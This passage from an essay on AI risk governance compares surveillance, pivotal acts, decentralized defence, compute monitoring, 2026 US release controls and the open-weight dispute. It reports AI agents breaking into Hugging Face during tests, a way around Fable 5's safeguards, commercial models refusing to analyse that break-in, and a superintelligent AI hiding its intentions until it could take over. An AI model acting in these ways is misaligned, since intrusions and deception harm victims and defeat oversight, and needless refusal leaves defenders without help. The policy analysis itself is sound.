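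Governments that wait for a clear threat before deciding on a surveillance system could act too late, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. They could build it early and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom admits that this too would make oppression more likely.

### Stopping dangerous AI before anyone builds it

Yudkowsky wants to control AI development rather than everybody's behavior. In *AGI Ruin* he argued that somebody must use an aligned AI for a "pivotal act" that prevents others from building a dangerous one. His example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train most AI, though he didn't intend it as an actual plan. In 2023 he called for an international ban on large training runs, with airstrikes on unauthorized data centers if necessary.

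A pivotal act would need less surveillance than the Panopticon but more trust in a small group. That group would briefly have a decisive strategic advantage, and outsiders might not have time to check what its AI would do. Rivals who expected the act would have a strong reason to sabotage the project.

Governments could pursue the same goal less drastically by licensing the largest training runs or forbidding companies to publish the weights of dangerous models.

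### Defense without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin objects that too many plans like these give a small group "extreme and opaque power", as quoted by Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site. His alternative is d/acc, which Big Think spells out as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that protect them without giving anyone control over others. The program for his 2024 talk *The d/acc Vision* lists computer security, defense against disease, physical resilience and better ways for the public to judge what is true.

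Clean indoor air has the advantage of protecting people whether or not they trust their government. Big Think cites a 2025 survey in which 17 percent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time, compared with 73 percent in 1958.

Bostrom also wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangers they protect against. But he points out that this can't solve the problem if attack still has the advantage after both sides have developed everything they can. Defensive acceleration is therefore a much better answer to hacking, where the number of flaws is limited, than to a weapon that nobody can block.

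Buterin accepts some central control. According to Coinlive, he proposed making users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm, and creating a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial hardware that would cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies approved every week. Each approval would cover all the chips at once, so nobody could shut down a rival's chips and keep running their own.

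Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, try to make monitoring less dangerous. They reject traditional surveillance by a central authority because it tends to lead to abuse. Letting citizens watch the authorities too would limit abuse but destroy privacy. They prefer a network of automatic monitors that alerts humans only if somebody breaks a rule that everyone agreed on in advance.

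William Binney, an American intelligence official, tried something similar with a program called ThinThread. It encrypted data about individuals, and analysts could read the data only after a judge found probable cause. Privacy safeguards like these depend on the people in charge choosing to keep them. The government canceled ThinThread shortly before September 11, 2001, and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections.

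Peterson and colleagues revive Drexler's idea of an "active shield" against weapons built from molecular machines. Many devices would detect and physically stop attacks, and monitor one another for malfunctions. Anyone could inspect the design, and all countries would deploy it at the same time. This would spread control among many parties, but it would not reduce the system's total power, because the shield would hold an effective monopoly on force. A flaw shared by all the devices could leave nobody able to correct them.

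The shield would also need secure computers. Peterson and colleagues say that researchers have known most of the techniques needed since the 1960s and 1970s, but that trillions of dollars' worth of products depend on insecure foundations. They suggest growing secure systems alongside the old ones, much as building codes require owners to add earthquake protection when they renovate. They doubt that a disaster would speed this up, because frightened organizations would probably spend more on familiar methods that don't work.

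Howard (2023), a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing AI development would create the dangerous concentration of power it was meant to prevent. A few companies would have the full models, and everyone else would get a restricted service. People who wanted power would then steal the models or take jobs at those companies. Howard would regulate risky uses instead. For example, if benchtop DNA printers could make a dangerous pathogen, securing every printer would be a big job, but a much smaller one than restricting every computer.

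This is a good argument when a harmful use depends on equipment that people can secure. Howard goes too far in claiming that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during OpenAI's own tests, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Rules that applied only to finished products would not have covered them.

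### Resilience and public laboratories

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want resilience, which they call the most neglected defense, to become central. A resilient society can absorb an attack and recover, so it doesn't have to identify every attacker. An earlier essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls attempts to stop AI from spreading brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint.

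Resilience requires work from far more people, and Downes, a blogger, reports this as the main objection to it. A government can order one company to withdraw a model within an afternoon, but securing thousands of hospitals takes much longer. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of American infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. Money can help with part of this, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes plans to support organizations that can't afford strong computer security. It also discusses protective equipment and indoor air cleaning.

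In the Journal of Democracy in 2023, Bengio proposed a middle position in which several secure, public-interest laboratories would work on defenses against rogue AI, with many countries overseeing them. If one laboratory failed or a government captured it, the others could continue. The laboratories would still need to keep some secrets, because research on defense can reveal how to attack. Somebody would also have to decide which countries could join, and a government that felt excluded might build its own system.

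### What each measure has to observe

| Measure | What somebody must observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring large computing clusters | Who has many advanced chips and how much training they do | Small clusters with better algorithms |
| Screening DNA orders | Sequences and customers at DNA suppliers | Suppliers that don't screen, and laboratories that make their own DNA |
| Early access for defenders | Who receives a new model and how they use it | Organizations that nobody selects |
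| Incident reporting | Failures that companies have noticed | Failures that companies overlook or hide |
| Liability | Harm that has happened and who caused it | Harm too large for anyone to pay for |

All five measures involve watching companies and equipment rather than people's private lives. A regulator might have to inspect a few hundred large data centers, whereas Bostrom's Panopticon would monitor 8 billion people. The data centers' owners also have lawyers and can challenge an inspector in court, which few people could do if an official misread their camera recordings.

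Liability requires the least observation because it applies after the harm is done. But a company worth $10 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $10 billion one. Incident reporting works sooner than liability. Hugging Face announced its break-in four days before OpenAI linked its own models to the attack, and a shared reporting center might have connected the two companies' evidence earlier.

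Chokepoints protect people only while dangerous projects have to pass through them, and computing power could stop being a chokepoint if training a dangerous model takes far fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train, and one advanced chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 1.26 × 10^22 a year. Training the model in a year then takes about 7,900 chips. If better algorithms cut the computation sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the number of chips needed also falls sixfold each year, even if the chips never improve.

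| Years from now | Chips needed to train the same model in a year | Whom a regulator would have to watch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,900 | Owners of large data centers |
| 1 | 1,300 | Owners of medium-sized data centers too |
| 2 | 220 | Many universities and companies |
| 3 | 37 | Small companies |
| 4 | 6 | Wealthy hobbyists |
| 5 | 1 | Anyone who can buy an advanced chip |

In this example, monitoring computing clusters turns into monitoring individuals within about five years. Howard quotes the AI policy researcher Yo Shavit, who studied how to build monitoring into chips and called policing citizens' personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard thinks control would require such policing, because volunteers could link their gaming computers to train a model together.

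The change could take longer. Progress in algorithms might slow, some algorithms work well only at large scale, and companies keep their best ones secret. But fixed compute thresholds are already going out of date. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less.

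Monitoring would remain useful against a takeover for longer than against a single catastrophic act. However cheap training became, a rogue AI would need a huge number of chips to run millions of copies of itself, but one copy might be enough to design a pathogen. Cheap training would therefore make DNA screening and defenses against disease more important.

### The American release controls of 2026

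On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a "voluntary framework" for the most capable AI models. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it (Tillipman 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*). An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models the framework covers. The order states that it creates no mandatory license.

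On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but said this method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

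The government lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on July 1. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was at first restored only to American organizations. Some Project Glasswing defenders, including foreign ones, therefore had to wait longer.

OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework but kept it secret. The advocacy group Protect Democracy then sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

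Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a de facto licensing system and gives his reasons in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government now influences which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it, although no single step created a license. With no public rules, officials could secretly give one political party a new model before an election and refuse it to the other, though Conner has no evidence that they have done so.

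Tillipman expects government purchasing to add to the pressure. An agency might first prefer suppliers whose models had gone through the framework, then buy only from them. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, arguing that the order was a sound start but should have been mandatory.

Some critics of the June order still want the government to be able to block a dangerous model. Anthropic supports this power if a law makes the process clear and fair. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions that officials must disclose and courts can review. Tillipman wants public testing standards and tests run by several approved organizations, so that no single agency has early access to every leading model.

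The June order showed that central control of hosted models can take effect within hours. It also took those models away from people who were using them for defense, and outsiders couldn't judge whether the danger justified the order. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order could not have removed copies people had already downloaded.

### The dispute over open weights

That last difference is the main argument for restricting open-weight models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that developers can't recall a published model and that users can remove its safeguards with further training. If a company discovers a month after release that its model helps people make weapons, it can fix a hosted version but not the downloaded copies.

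Supporters of open weights answer that defenders need models nobody can switch off or restrict. For example, commercial models refused to analyze the July break-in at Hugging Face, but the open-weight GLM-5.2 analyzed it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that a mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread. Just Security warns that ending American open-weight development would probably push other countries toward Chinese models without slowing China down.

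The dispute grew after US officials suggested restricting Chinese models and the Treasury Secretary said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare. Many of the signers sell chips, computing power or services that people use with open models, so they also have a commercial interest. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should have the same duty as other developers to reduce foreseeable risks.

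The law may limit how far the US government can regulate open-weight AI models. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings leave it little room to do so. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include free speech protections either way.

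Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, would wait to ban open weights. He expects governments to ban them soon after the first serious AI-assisted crime. He also thinks AI will make biological attacks twice as deadly before it makes them 1,000 times as deadly, so a small attack would serve as a warning. He makes an exception for AI takeover, because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it could win.

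Alexander admits that attacks are rare and that AI might improve too quickly for a warning to come in time. Going from twice as deadly to 1,000 times as deadly takes about nine doublings. Suppose somebody attempts an attack once a year on average. If deadliness doubles every six months, the nine doublings take four and a half years, and the chance of no attempt in that time is about 1 percent, so waiting for a warning is reasonable. If deadliness doubles every month, they take nine months, and the chance of no attempt is about 47 percent, which makes waiting much riskier.

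### Which mistakes people can undo

| Decision | If it turns out to be wrong |
|---|---|
| Publish a model's weights | Nobody can take them back |
| Withhold a model's weights | The developer can publish them later, but users lose time |
| Leave a company's network poorly protected | The company can usually rebuild after an attack |
| Fail to stop a contagious pathogen | Nobody can bring back the dead |
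| Require a license that expires after two years | Lawmakers can let it lapse |
| Build permanent surveillance of everyone | The people in charge may be able to stop anyone from removing it |

When a single failure could kill millions, too little control is a worse mistake than too much. This is a good reason to screen DNA orders and to test a model before publishing its weights. For most hacking, too much control may do more lasting harm, because victims can often recover but new government powers tend to remain.

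The danger of permanent control also adds up over time. If a despot had a 1 percent chance each year of taking over a worldwide surveillance system, the total chance would be about 39 percent over 50 years, but only about 2 percent over two years. Temporary control would therefore be much safer, provided that courts and voters could actually end it.

Governments also take a risk if they withhold powerful models for years, because the few companies and agencies that have them could become too strong for anyone else to challenge, as Howard fears. An expiry date on a license would then offer little protection, because the people the license had made powerful would decide whether to renew it.
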